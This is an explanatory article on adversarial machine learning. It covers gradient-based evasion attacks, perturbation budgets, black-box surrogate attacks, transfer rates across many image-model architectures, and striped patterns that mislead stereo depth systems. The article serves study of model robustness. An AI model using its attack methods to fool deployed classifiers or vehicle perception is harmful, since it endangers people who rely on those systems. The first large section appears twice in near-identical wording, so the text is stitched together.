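# Why machine learning models of every kind can be led into wrong decisions, and how far they can be trusted

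## What does it mean to lead a model into a wrong decision?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition, malware scanners and the vision systems of self-driving cars all work this way. Since the early 2000s, researchers have found that an attacker can often make such a program fail by preparing an input for that purpose. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies this, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has now given it an official vocabulary. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks partly by when they happen. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training examples before anyone uses the model, while evasion attacks leave the model alone and change only what goes into it. That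 input, called a crafted input, can be an image, a piece of text or a move in a board game.

### From numbers to a label

Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier that reads road signs might receive a small colour photograph, 32 pixels by 32, as 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The classifier is a function that turns those numbers into one score per class (stop, yield, speed limit 80 and so on), and its answer is the class with the highest score. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describe image classifiers this way in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Programmers don't write a step that checks for an octagon or the letters S-T-O-P, so if the classifier does anything like that, it learned to do so in training.

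The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. To set them, the developer collects correctly labeled photographs and picks a loss, a formula that gives a large value when the correct class scores low and a small value when it scores high. The training algorithm computes the gradient, a list of how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with another batch of photographs.

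An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round. Hold the weights fixed, treat the 3,072 brightness values as the adjustable numbers, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Call it g. For a small change δ to the photograph,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g,

where the dot means: multiply each value's change by its slope, and add up the results. Suppose one step of extra brightness at point A raises the loss by 3, and one step at point B lowers it by 4. Then the attacker brightens A, darkens B, and the loss goes up by 7. In a real photograph there are thousands of such contributions to collect. As Bastounis and colleagues note, the slopes are cheap to obtain, because the procedure is close to the one that training already uses. The approximation holds only near the starting point, so many attacks take a small step, recompute the slopes and step again.

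### Four ways to misread a stop sign

Suppose the classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit 80". That could have come about in four quite different ways.

A wrong decision may be an ordinary error, where the photograph is of the same sort as the training photographs but the classifier gets it wrong, as it does with, say, one sign in a hundred. The developer can estimate this rate by holding back some labelled photographs from training and counting the mistakes on them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from the field.

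The cause can also be random noise, such as the grain of a cheap sensor at dusk. Noise changes the brightness values independently of the slopes. At points A and B, the four equally likely combinations of one step up or down change the loss by +7, +1, −1 and −7, which average to zero. More generally, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that noise that averages zero has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction. Strong noise does cause mistakes, but if each of the 3,072 values is equally likely to move up or down, the chance that they all move in the harmful direction is one in 2 to the power 3,072.

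Conditions may also have changed since the classifier was tested. Snow may cover half the sign, the car may have crossed a border to where the lettering is different, or the manufacturer may have fitted a new camera. The error rate measured in the laboratory then no longer applies, and failures can become frequent and dangerous. However, snow does not target the classifier's weaknesses, and the developer can photograph snowy signs and retrain the classifier without the weather changing in response.

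Finally, someone may have caused the error on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, in a pattern computed to make a sign classifier fail. What reaches the camera then depends on the classifier, and if the developer retrains it, the attacker can compute new stickers. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes this problem from changing conditions. Learning methods for drifting data allow the source of the data to change over time, but they do not allow that change to depend on the classifier.

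Random testing can miss failures that an opponent can find by searching. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up even one failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. An opponent who follows the model's gradients may reach the failure in a few dozen steps. An average-case claim about typical inputs, such as "The classifier reads 99% of signs correctly," is therefore weak evidence for a worst-case claim about every input in a set, such as "No sticker of this size will fool it."

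Worst-case testing can be worth doing even where nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a strong, deliberate search finds no failure, unforeseen randomness is unlikely to cause one either. They also admit that the road sign example may matter little to real attackers, who have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. A vandal could also just take the sign down. People do attack systems when there is money to gain. In the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in connection with unemployment benefits. These attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. None of these methods requires a gradient, so the mathematically tidy attacks are only part of what a deployed system faces.

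### How much may the attacker change?

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that has been deliberately changed slightly, so that a person would still judge it as before but the model does not. Carlini and colleagues use the term more broadly for any input designed to force an error, but for images they limit the size of the change.

That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. An altered photograph x′ counts as a success if its distance from the original x is at most ε and the classifier gets it wrong. This definition assumes that no change within ε alters what the picture shows.

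There is more than one way to measure the distance. The largest-change norm, written ℓ∞, measures only the largest change to any single value. Digital images commonly store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows eight steps either way. A pixel's red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range, and its green and blue values can shift as much. Although each change is small, the photograph's 3,072 values have 17 options each (slightly fewer near black or white), which gives something like 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions. Nobody can try them all, which is why the gradient matters so much.

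The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it restricts the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, which is also enough to turn a single black pixel completely white. The choice of norm also changes the best attack. At points A and B, an attacker can raise the loss by 7 if the largest change is limited to one step. If the Euclidean distance is limited to one step, the attacker can raise the loss by only 5, by moving A by 0.6 of a step and B by 0.8, in proportion to their slopes.

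Neither norm suits stickers, which change a small region a great deal, or malware, where the altered program must still do its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument is a judgment rather than a proven result, since the budgets let an attacker set individual pixels at will, which someone with stickers cannot do.

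Researchers have also posed the attacker's problem in two ways. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, fixed the budget and looked for the most confident mistake within it, because an input that only just crosses the boundary between two classes stops working when the defender shifts the threshold slightly. Their algorithm repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient, moves the result back to the edge of the budget if it falls outside, and stops when further steps bring no real gain.

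### What does the attacker know?

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, for instance "speed limit 80" in place of "stop". Without a threat model, a success rate has little meaning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. It covers both patches that make a robot do its task badly and hidden triggers that make it do what the attacker chose, and the success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

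## What does it mean to lead a model into a wrong decision?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition, malware scanners and the vision systems of self-driving cars all work this way. Since the early 2000s, researchers have found that someone can often make such a program fail by preparing an input for that purpose. The field that studies this is called adversarial machine learning, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now publishes an official vocabulary for it. That report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by when they happen. An attacker can "poison" a model by tampering with its training examples before anyone uses it, or carry out an evasion attack by leaving the model alone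 and changing only its input. This crafted input can be an image, a piece of text or a move in a board game.

### From numbers to a label

Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that put an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier that reads road signs, for example, might receive a small colour photograph, 32 by 32 pixels, as 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The classifier is a function that turns these numbers into one score for each class (stop, yield, speed limit 80 and so on), and its answer is the class with the highest score. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes image classifiers this way. No programmer has added a step that checks for an octagon or the letters S-T-O-P, so if the classifier does anything like that, it learned to do so in training.

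The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. To set them, the developer collects correctly labeled photographs and picks a loss, a formula that gives a large value when the correct class scores low and a small value when it scores high. The training algorithm calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another batch of photographs.

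An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round: hold the weights fixed, treat the 3,072 brightness values as the adjustable numbers, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Call it g. For a small change δ to the photograph x,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g,

where the dot means: multiply each value's change by its slope, and add up the results. Suppose one step of extra brightness at point A raises the loss by 3, and one step at point B lowers it by 4. Then the attacker brightens A, darkens B, and the loss goes up by 7. In a real photograph there are thousands of such contributions to collect. As Bastounis and colleagues note, the slopes are cheap to obtain, because the procedure is close to the one that training already uses. The approximation holds only near the starting point, so many attacks take a small step, recompute the slopes and step again.

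### Four ways to misread a stop sign

Suppose the classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit 80". That could have come about in four quite different ways.

The wrong decision may be an ordinary error. The photograph is similar to the training photographs, but the classifier gets it wrong, as it does with, say, one sign in a hundred. The developer can estimate this rate by holding back some labelled photographs from training and counting the classifier's mistakes on them. Vassilev and colleagues leave such errors outside the field.

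The cause can also be random noise, such as the grain of a cheap sensor at dusk. Noise changes the brightness values without regard to the slopes. At points A and B, the four equally likely combinations of one step up or down change the loss by +7, +1, −1 and −7, which average to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes the general point that noise that averages zero has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction. Strong noise does cause mistakes, but if each of the 3,072 values is equally likely to move up or down, the chance that they all move in the harmful direction is one in 2 to the power 3,072.

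Conditions may also have changed. Snow may cover half the sign, the car may have crossed into a country with different lettering, or the manufacturer may have fitted a new camera. The laboratory error rate then no longer applies, and failures can become frequent and dangerous. Still, nobody places the snow where the classifier is weakest. The developer can photograph snowy signs and retrain the classifier, and the weather won't change in response.

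Finally, someone may have caused the error on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers got past a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In such an attack, what reaches the camera depends on the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) explains how this differs from changing conditions. Learning methods for drifting data allow the source of the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. If the developer retrains the classifier, the attacker can work out new stickers.

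Testing on random inputs can also miss failures that an opponent could find by searching. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An opponent instead follows the slopes towards the failure. "The classifier reads 99% of signs correctly" is an average-case claim, about typical inputs. A good score on ordinary photographs is weak evidence for a worst-case claim such as "No sticker of this size will fool it", which covers every input in a set.

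Worst-case testing can be worth doing even where nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a strong, deliberate search finds no failure, unforeseen randomness is unlikely to cause one either. They also admit that the road sign, a common example in the literature, may matter little to real attackers, who have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. A vandal could also simply take the sign down. People do attack systems when there is money to be gained. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, made by people trying to claim unemployment benefits. They used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. None of these methods requires the attacker to compute a gradient, so mathematically precise attacks are only part of what a deployed system faces.

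### How much may the attacker change?

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly so that the model judges it differently, though a person would not. Usage varies, and Carlini and colleagues first apply the term to any input designed to force an error, then narrow it by limiting the size of the change.

That limit is the perturbation budget, ε. An attack succeeds if the altered photograph is at most ε from the original and the classifier misclassifies it. This assumes that no change within ε alters what the picture shows.

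One way to measure the distance is the largest-change norm, or ℓ∞, which counts only the change in the value that moved furthest. Digital images commonly store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale this to run from 0 to 1, so that one step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows eight steps either way. A pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range, and its green and blue values may move just as far. Each pixel changes very little, but the whole photograph has 3,072 values with 17 options each (fewer for values near the ends of the range), which makes about 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions. Nobody can try them all, which is why the gradient matters so much.

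The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2, is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, which is also enough to turn a single black pixel completely white. The choice of norm also changes the best attack. At points A and B, a largest-change limit of one step lets the attacker raise the loss by 7. A Euclidean limit of one step allows a rise of only 5, which the attacker gets by moving A by 0.6 of a step and B by 0.8, in proportion to their slopes.

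Neither norm suits stickers, which change a small region a great deal, or malware, which must still do its damage after it is altered. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are a highly limited model of real threats. They defend them as a minimum because they expect that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This is a judgment rather than a theorem, since someone with stickers cannot set individual pixels at will.

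Researchers have also posed the attacker's problem in two ways. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, set a limit on the size of the change and looked for the most confident mistake within it. They wanted a confident mistake because an input that only just crosses the boundary between two classes stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly. Their algorithm takes small steps along the gradient, moves the input back to the limit whenever a step exceeds it, and stops when further steps bring no real gain.

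### What does the attacker know?

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "speed limit 80" in place of "stop". A success rate means little until the threat model is clear. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that rates from different threat models are not comparable.

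In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but may still be able to submit photographs, read the scores or just the final labels, and estimate the gradient from how the answers change. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, dispute the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. Anyone attacking a sign classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what the training pictures looked like.

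That knowledge is enough to build a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the target. The attacker collects similar data, labels it (with the target's answers, if available), trains the surrogate on it, and uses white-box methods to craft inputs that fool the surrogate. An input transfers if it also fools the target. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files using surrogates trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the targets were trained on, and succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

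Secrecy is therefore unreliable, and Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except easily replaceable secrets, such as a cryptographic key. Cryptographers have worked on this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century. A defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box tests became the most common kind partly because researchers publish their models and defences openly, so others can run the strongest attacks on them.

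Once the threat model is settled, researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest known attack within the budget. They would rather measure the worst loss possible within the budget, averaged over inputs, but computing that exactly is usually intractable. They therefore run the best attacks they have, and a better attack can only lower the score. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, because the classifier that is more accurate on unmodified inputs may be the one whose accuracy collapses sooner.

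### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 and to work on spam filtering, where the attackers were real and had a financial motive. Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which the spammer loses something with every alteration, and so alters a message only if getting it through is worth more. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two common kinds of filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either one. When the attacker could learn from test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek also dropped the earlier assumption that the attacker knows the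 filter perfectly, an early step from white-box to black-box attacks.

Those filters were linear, meaning that they added up one weight per word and compared the total with a threshold. Many researchers hoped that models with more complicated boundaries would resist evasion. Biggio and Roli describe a PDF malware detector from 2013, on which its designers' most aggressive attack succeeded with 0.025% of malicious files. But that attack suited linear models. Biggio and colleagues instead followed the gradient to evade detectors that count keywords in a PDF. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them is likely to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector, and nonlinear detectors failed too. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, but only because their gradients were close to zero over wide regions, which stalled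 the search. When the researchers added a term that moved each file towards the legitimate ones, evasion became far more likely.

Szegedy and colleagues made the same discovery independently while trying to find out what deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had learned about objects. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a different class. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected the background or the shape of the object to change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, and the team named the altered images "adversarial examples".

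## Are models of every architecture, training recipe and dataset affected?

Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial images made using one network also fooled other networks. They had thought it natural to expect the smallest harmful change to differ from one training run to the next, because training usually starts from random weights and ends with slightly different ones each time.

There is strong evidence that someone who attacks a given model directly can nearly always make it fail, whatever its architecture, training settings or data, at least if the model has no special defence. The separate claim that a single crafted input fools every model is only partly true, and the success rates behind it range from under 1% to nearly 100%.

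### Digits split into two halves

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network, with the same layout as the first network, on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits.

For each network, the researchers then altered the test digits as little as they could until the network got every one wrong, and tested the other two networks on the altered digits. The changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06, which means a pixel typically changed by roughly that much on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

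Digits altered to fool the first network also fooled the other network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but the network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. Random noise of the same strength produced an error rate of about 2.5%, hardly more than the networks had without it, so at this size there was some transfer between the two halves, though not much.

The researchers then strengthened each pattern of changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 without altering the pattern itself. The two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same strength still caused errors less than 3% of the time. Noise ten times stronger made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. So the direction of the change carried over between networks much better than the first figures suggest, but the change had to be large enough to push a digit across the second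 network's own boundary.

The figures people usually quote are on the high side. Before strengthening, the rate was 26.2% from the first network to the second, but only 6.25% from the second to the first. After strengthening, the four transfers between the two halves ranged from 22% to 50%. Sharing a layout didn't raise the rate. Digits altered for the third network fooled the network with the same layout 27% of the time and the differently sized one 50% of the time.

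### Trees, neighbours and a majority vote

Those three networks were still similar to one another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five different ways of learning to read the same digits. One was a neural network. Another, logistic regression, gives each pixel a weight for each digit and adds them up. A linear support vector machine also adds up weights, but training places its boundaries as far as possible from the nearest examples. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images instead of learning weights, finds the few that most resemble the new one, and copies their label. The researchers also built an ensemble in which all five voted.

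Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are an important test of whether the weakness depends on gradients, because they have no smooth slope for an attacker to follow. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves a tree's answer unchanged, but the answer jumps if the change crosses a threshold. Papernot and colleagues designed a separate attack for trees and found all five techniques vulnerable, including these two, which suggests that the weakness does not depend on gradients.

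The altered digits also fooled models other than the one they were made for. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits made to fool logistic regression, which is perhaps unsurprising, since both draw straight boundaries through the same data. But the decision tree, which works on a different principle, misclassified 87.42% of them. The vote was wrong on 44.14%, so running several models side by side is not enough on its own to provide safety.

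The 91% figure alone gives a misleading picture of this study, because some of the other rates were very low. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the inputs, depending on which of the five techniques the attacker used as a surrogate. The nearest-neighbour classifier also held up fairly well. The decision tree was the most easily fooled, with rates from 47.20% to 89.29%.

The changes were also large. For most of the surrogates, the attack could move every pixel by a quarter of the distance from black to white, or about 64 steps out of 255, which is eight times the common limit of 8. Such a change is easy to see, although the digit stays legible. The attack on trees could not be scaled up to match. Its changes averaged 1.05% by the researchers' measure of total change, against 11.5% for the others. Inputs made using a tree were therefore less likely to fool other models,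 and this difference in size may explain part of the spread in the results.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how either worked. They sent each 800 queries, trained a logistic regression surrogate on the answers, and crafted images of digits to fool the surrogate. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of these images and the Google classifier 88.94%.

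### Do newer image models escape?

Digits are easy to classify, and image classifiers have changed a lot since 2016. The standard design then was the convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture and builds its answer from local patterns. Transformers cut the picture into patches and process each one using information from all the others. State-space models, which are newer, process the patches one at a time and keep a running summary. Most experiments on these designs use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals in 1,000 classes.

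None of these designs protects a model from an attacker who has its weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, on 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A plain iterative attack, which takes ten small steps along the gradient, fooled the convolutional network ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the photographs. Most of the attacks designed for a vision transformer fooled that transformer on more than 99%.

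The plain attack's images, made on ResNet-50, fooled other models less often. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and the transformer ViT only 7.5% of the time. A cruder version that takes a single large step fooled ResNet-50 itself less often (49.2%) but VGG-16 and ViT more often (54.6% and 11.9%). Wang and colleagues call this overfitting, because with more steps the attack increasingly exploits quirks that only the surrogate, here ResNet-50, has.

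Many attacks improve transfer by randomly resizing, shifting or distorting the picture while computing the slopes, so that the final change works on many versions of the input and depends less on the particular model. The strongest attack in the comparison, called OPS, adds random perturbations to such transformations. Its images, made with the same ResNet-50 surrogate and budget, fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time and ViT 90.6% of the time. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a real difference between two models. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did no better than older ones under the same settings, so the rates in individual papers call for some caution.

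Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, covered more models with a single surrogate. They trained small networks, called generators, that take a photograph and produce an altered version in one go. Each generator learned to disturb one channel in the middle of VGG-16. The researchers then tried the altered photographs on 41 other ImageNet models, with a budget of 10/255, and counted how often the predicted label changed. (They used one of the 41 to help choose the best generators.)

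| Group of target models | One attempt | Up to 10 attempts | Up to 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 18 hybrid and other efficient models | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| 7 transformers | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |

Models that resemble VGG-16 less are generally less likely to fail on an image made for VGG-16, but the failure rates vary widely within groups. In the middle group, MobileViT's answer changed on 92.1% of the photographs after one attempt, and CrossViT's on only 19.2%. The rate for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, was 49.8%, far below its group's average. No generator was the best against every target, and the most successful one came first on 23 of the 41 models.

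Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than in the other. In the experiments of *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), images made on the convolutional network Inception-v3 fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 far less often than images made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3. The distance between two architectures therefore can't explain transfer alone, since it is the same in both directions.

Some of the most recent evidence on state-space models comes from *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026). The researchers used an AI image editor to alter the background, weather, or material and colour of a photograph, rather than making small changes to its pixels. A language model that can also read images proposed the edits. The researchers scored each result by how close it brought the target model to a mistake, then combined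 the edits that worked. They queried the target at most 100 times for each photograph.

The edits succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs across eight models, two of each of four kinds: convolutional, transformer, state-space and adversarially trained. The two state-space models, Vision Mamba and MambaVision, failed on 90.9% and 77.9%. The edits succeeded less often, on about 31% to 63% of photographs, against models they had not been made for.

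These numbers are harder to interpret because a language model, rather than people, judged whether each edited picture still showed the same object, and because an unusual background or heavy fog can cause mistakes even when nobody is searching for a weakness. Song and colleagues reused their editing instructions on 21,500 new photographs. Instructions found with the full search on one transformer caused errors on 43.4% of them, averaged over the models. Instructions from a simpler version without the guided search still caused errors on 31.1%. Much of the effect may therefore come from the change in conditions, and the rest from the attacker's search.

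The same study also reports results for four earlier query-based methods, whose altered images stay closer to the original. The best of them fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of photographs within 100 queries, but MambaVision on only 20.9%. Newer models can therefore be harder to attack with few queries. This helps if a company limits how often strangers can query its model, but it is little evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who has the weights.

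### Does the training recipe matter?

The training recipe mostly affects how hard an attacker must work to fool a model. Szegedy and colleagues trained three simple linear classifiers on digits using weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small during training, set to 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. As the penalty increased, the average change needed to make a classifier fail on every training digit rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but the error on ordinary test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

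Learning without labels didn't remove the weakness either. One of the researchers' digit classifiers was built on an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reproduce its input. It was the most resistant to images made for other models, but images made specifically for it still fooled it. The researchers also fooled a classifier that recognised cars using features from a network of about a billion adjustable numbers, which had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They report that they could always find an adversarial example close to the original, for every network they studied.

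Ordinary improvements in training can help. Wang and colleagues note that recent ResNet weights in a widely used software library, trained with more heavily varied images, are more robust than the older weights for the same architecture. They recommend testing against the newer ones. Two papers that report results for "ResNet-50" may therefore have tested rather different models.

The recipe with the clearest effect is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared normally and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. For the transfer tests, they crafted adversarial images on four small, normally trained models and showed them to eight larger models of each kind. With 2,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, average accuracy was 32.88% for the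 normally trained targets and 48.09% for the adversarially trained ones.

That is a real improvement, but accuracy below one half is still far from safe, especially since the attacker had no access to the target models. Images made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred even better to both kinds of target. The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. In Song and colleagues' experiment with edited photographs, the two adversarially trained models were the easiest of the eight to fool, with rates of 95.9% and 97.7%.

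### Does it depend on the data?

Two networks can share a weakness even when they are trained on different halves of MNIST. Papernot and colleagues split the training set into five separate groups of 10,000 digits and trained one model of each technique on each group, for 25 models in total. More than 94% of the altered digits transferred between logistic regression models trained on different groups, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Both rates are far above the 5.9% that Szegedy and colleagues first measured between halves, but the attack on the networks could change each pixel by 0.3, nearly a third of the full range.

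All of those digits still came from one collection, in much the same style. Nakka and Alahi ran a harder test, with models trained to tell apart species of birds, types of aircraft or makes of car. The generators that altered the pictures were trained on ImageNet photographs, not on these collections. Before the attack, nine such models had an average accuracy of 90.8%. One altered version of each picture reduced this to 40.9%. When the attacker could try 40 versions and needed only one to work, accuracy fell to 12.4%. So an attacker doesn't need the target's training data, or even the same set of labels. But all nine models built on related convolutional designs, which probably made the attack easier.

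In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on four collections of medical images, with seven attacks and five budgets, for 3,500 configurations in total. They report that images crafted using one transformer fooled another more than 91% of the time, and images crafted using one convolutional network fooled another 72% to 82% of the time.

I would not read these as rates of misdiagnosis, and neither should a hospital.

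The models had learned to label ImageNet's everyday objects but not to make the diagnoses, because the researchers did not retrain them on the medical images. Success rates also barely rose with the size of the change. When the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transferred attacks on convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success has little to do with the size of the change, but a simpler explanation is that many of these answers would have counted as wrong without any attack. The researchers also tested transfer only within each family, never from a convolutional network to a transformer. Finlayson and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite, provided more direct evidence when they showed that small changes could flip the diagnoses of classifiers for chest X-rays and skin images.

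### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

Models that judge distance are affected too, not just those that classify. Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears to shift more between the left and right pictures than a distant one does, so the software looks for the shift that makes the pictures match best and converts it into a distance.

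Stripes break this procedure. *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out the problem as follows. Let C(x, d) be the cost of matching pixel x in the left picture with the pixel d places over in the right one. The software picks the d with the lowest cost. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n,

and several shifts match almost equally well. Suppose a striped panel stands 7 metres away, its true shift is 30 pixels, and the stripes repeat every 20. Shifts of 10 and 50 pixels then look just as good. Since distance is inversely proportional to shift, the software could place the panel at 21 metres or at 4.2.

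The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes tests on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, all of which had this weakness. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that a striped fence could do the same without an attacker. The university's account gives no success rates, so how often the weakness causes a failure is unclear.

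A small patch needs a more carefully designed pattern than simple stripes to mislead a stereo depth model. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a plain repeated pattern at 7 metres produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes separate searches for effective patterns against different stereo models. The searches found patterns with a similar structure, including repeated blocks, and these patterns transferred well from one model to another.

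This is about the closest the evidence comes to a universal crafted input, and the reason is fairly plain. The pair of pictures is itself ambiguous, so any method that relies on matching them faces the same ambiguity, whether or not it uses machine learning. The altered photographs are different, because a photograph of a dog with a few faint changes still contains everything a person needs to recognise the dog.

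### Can one input fool them all?

The claim that nearly every undefended model is vulnerable rests on experiments, and it can't hold for every conceivable program. No attacker can change the answer of a classifier that outputs "stop" for every picture, but that classifier is useless. To a lesser degree, the heavily penalised digit classifier is also harder to fool but less accurate. In the experiments above, no model that did its job well and had no special defence withstood a determined direct attack.

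For the claim about a single input, average rates can mislead in both directions. If an image fools model A half the time and model B half the time, it's possible that no image fools both. OPS does much better than that. Wang and colleagues tried its images on eight normally trained models, four convolutional and four based on transformers, including the surrogate. The share of images that failed to fool a model ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%, and the eight shares add up to 24.8%. Even if no two models ever resisted the same image, at least 75% of the images must have fooled all eight. (The count includes any photographs that a model would have got wrong anyway.)

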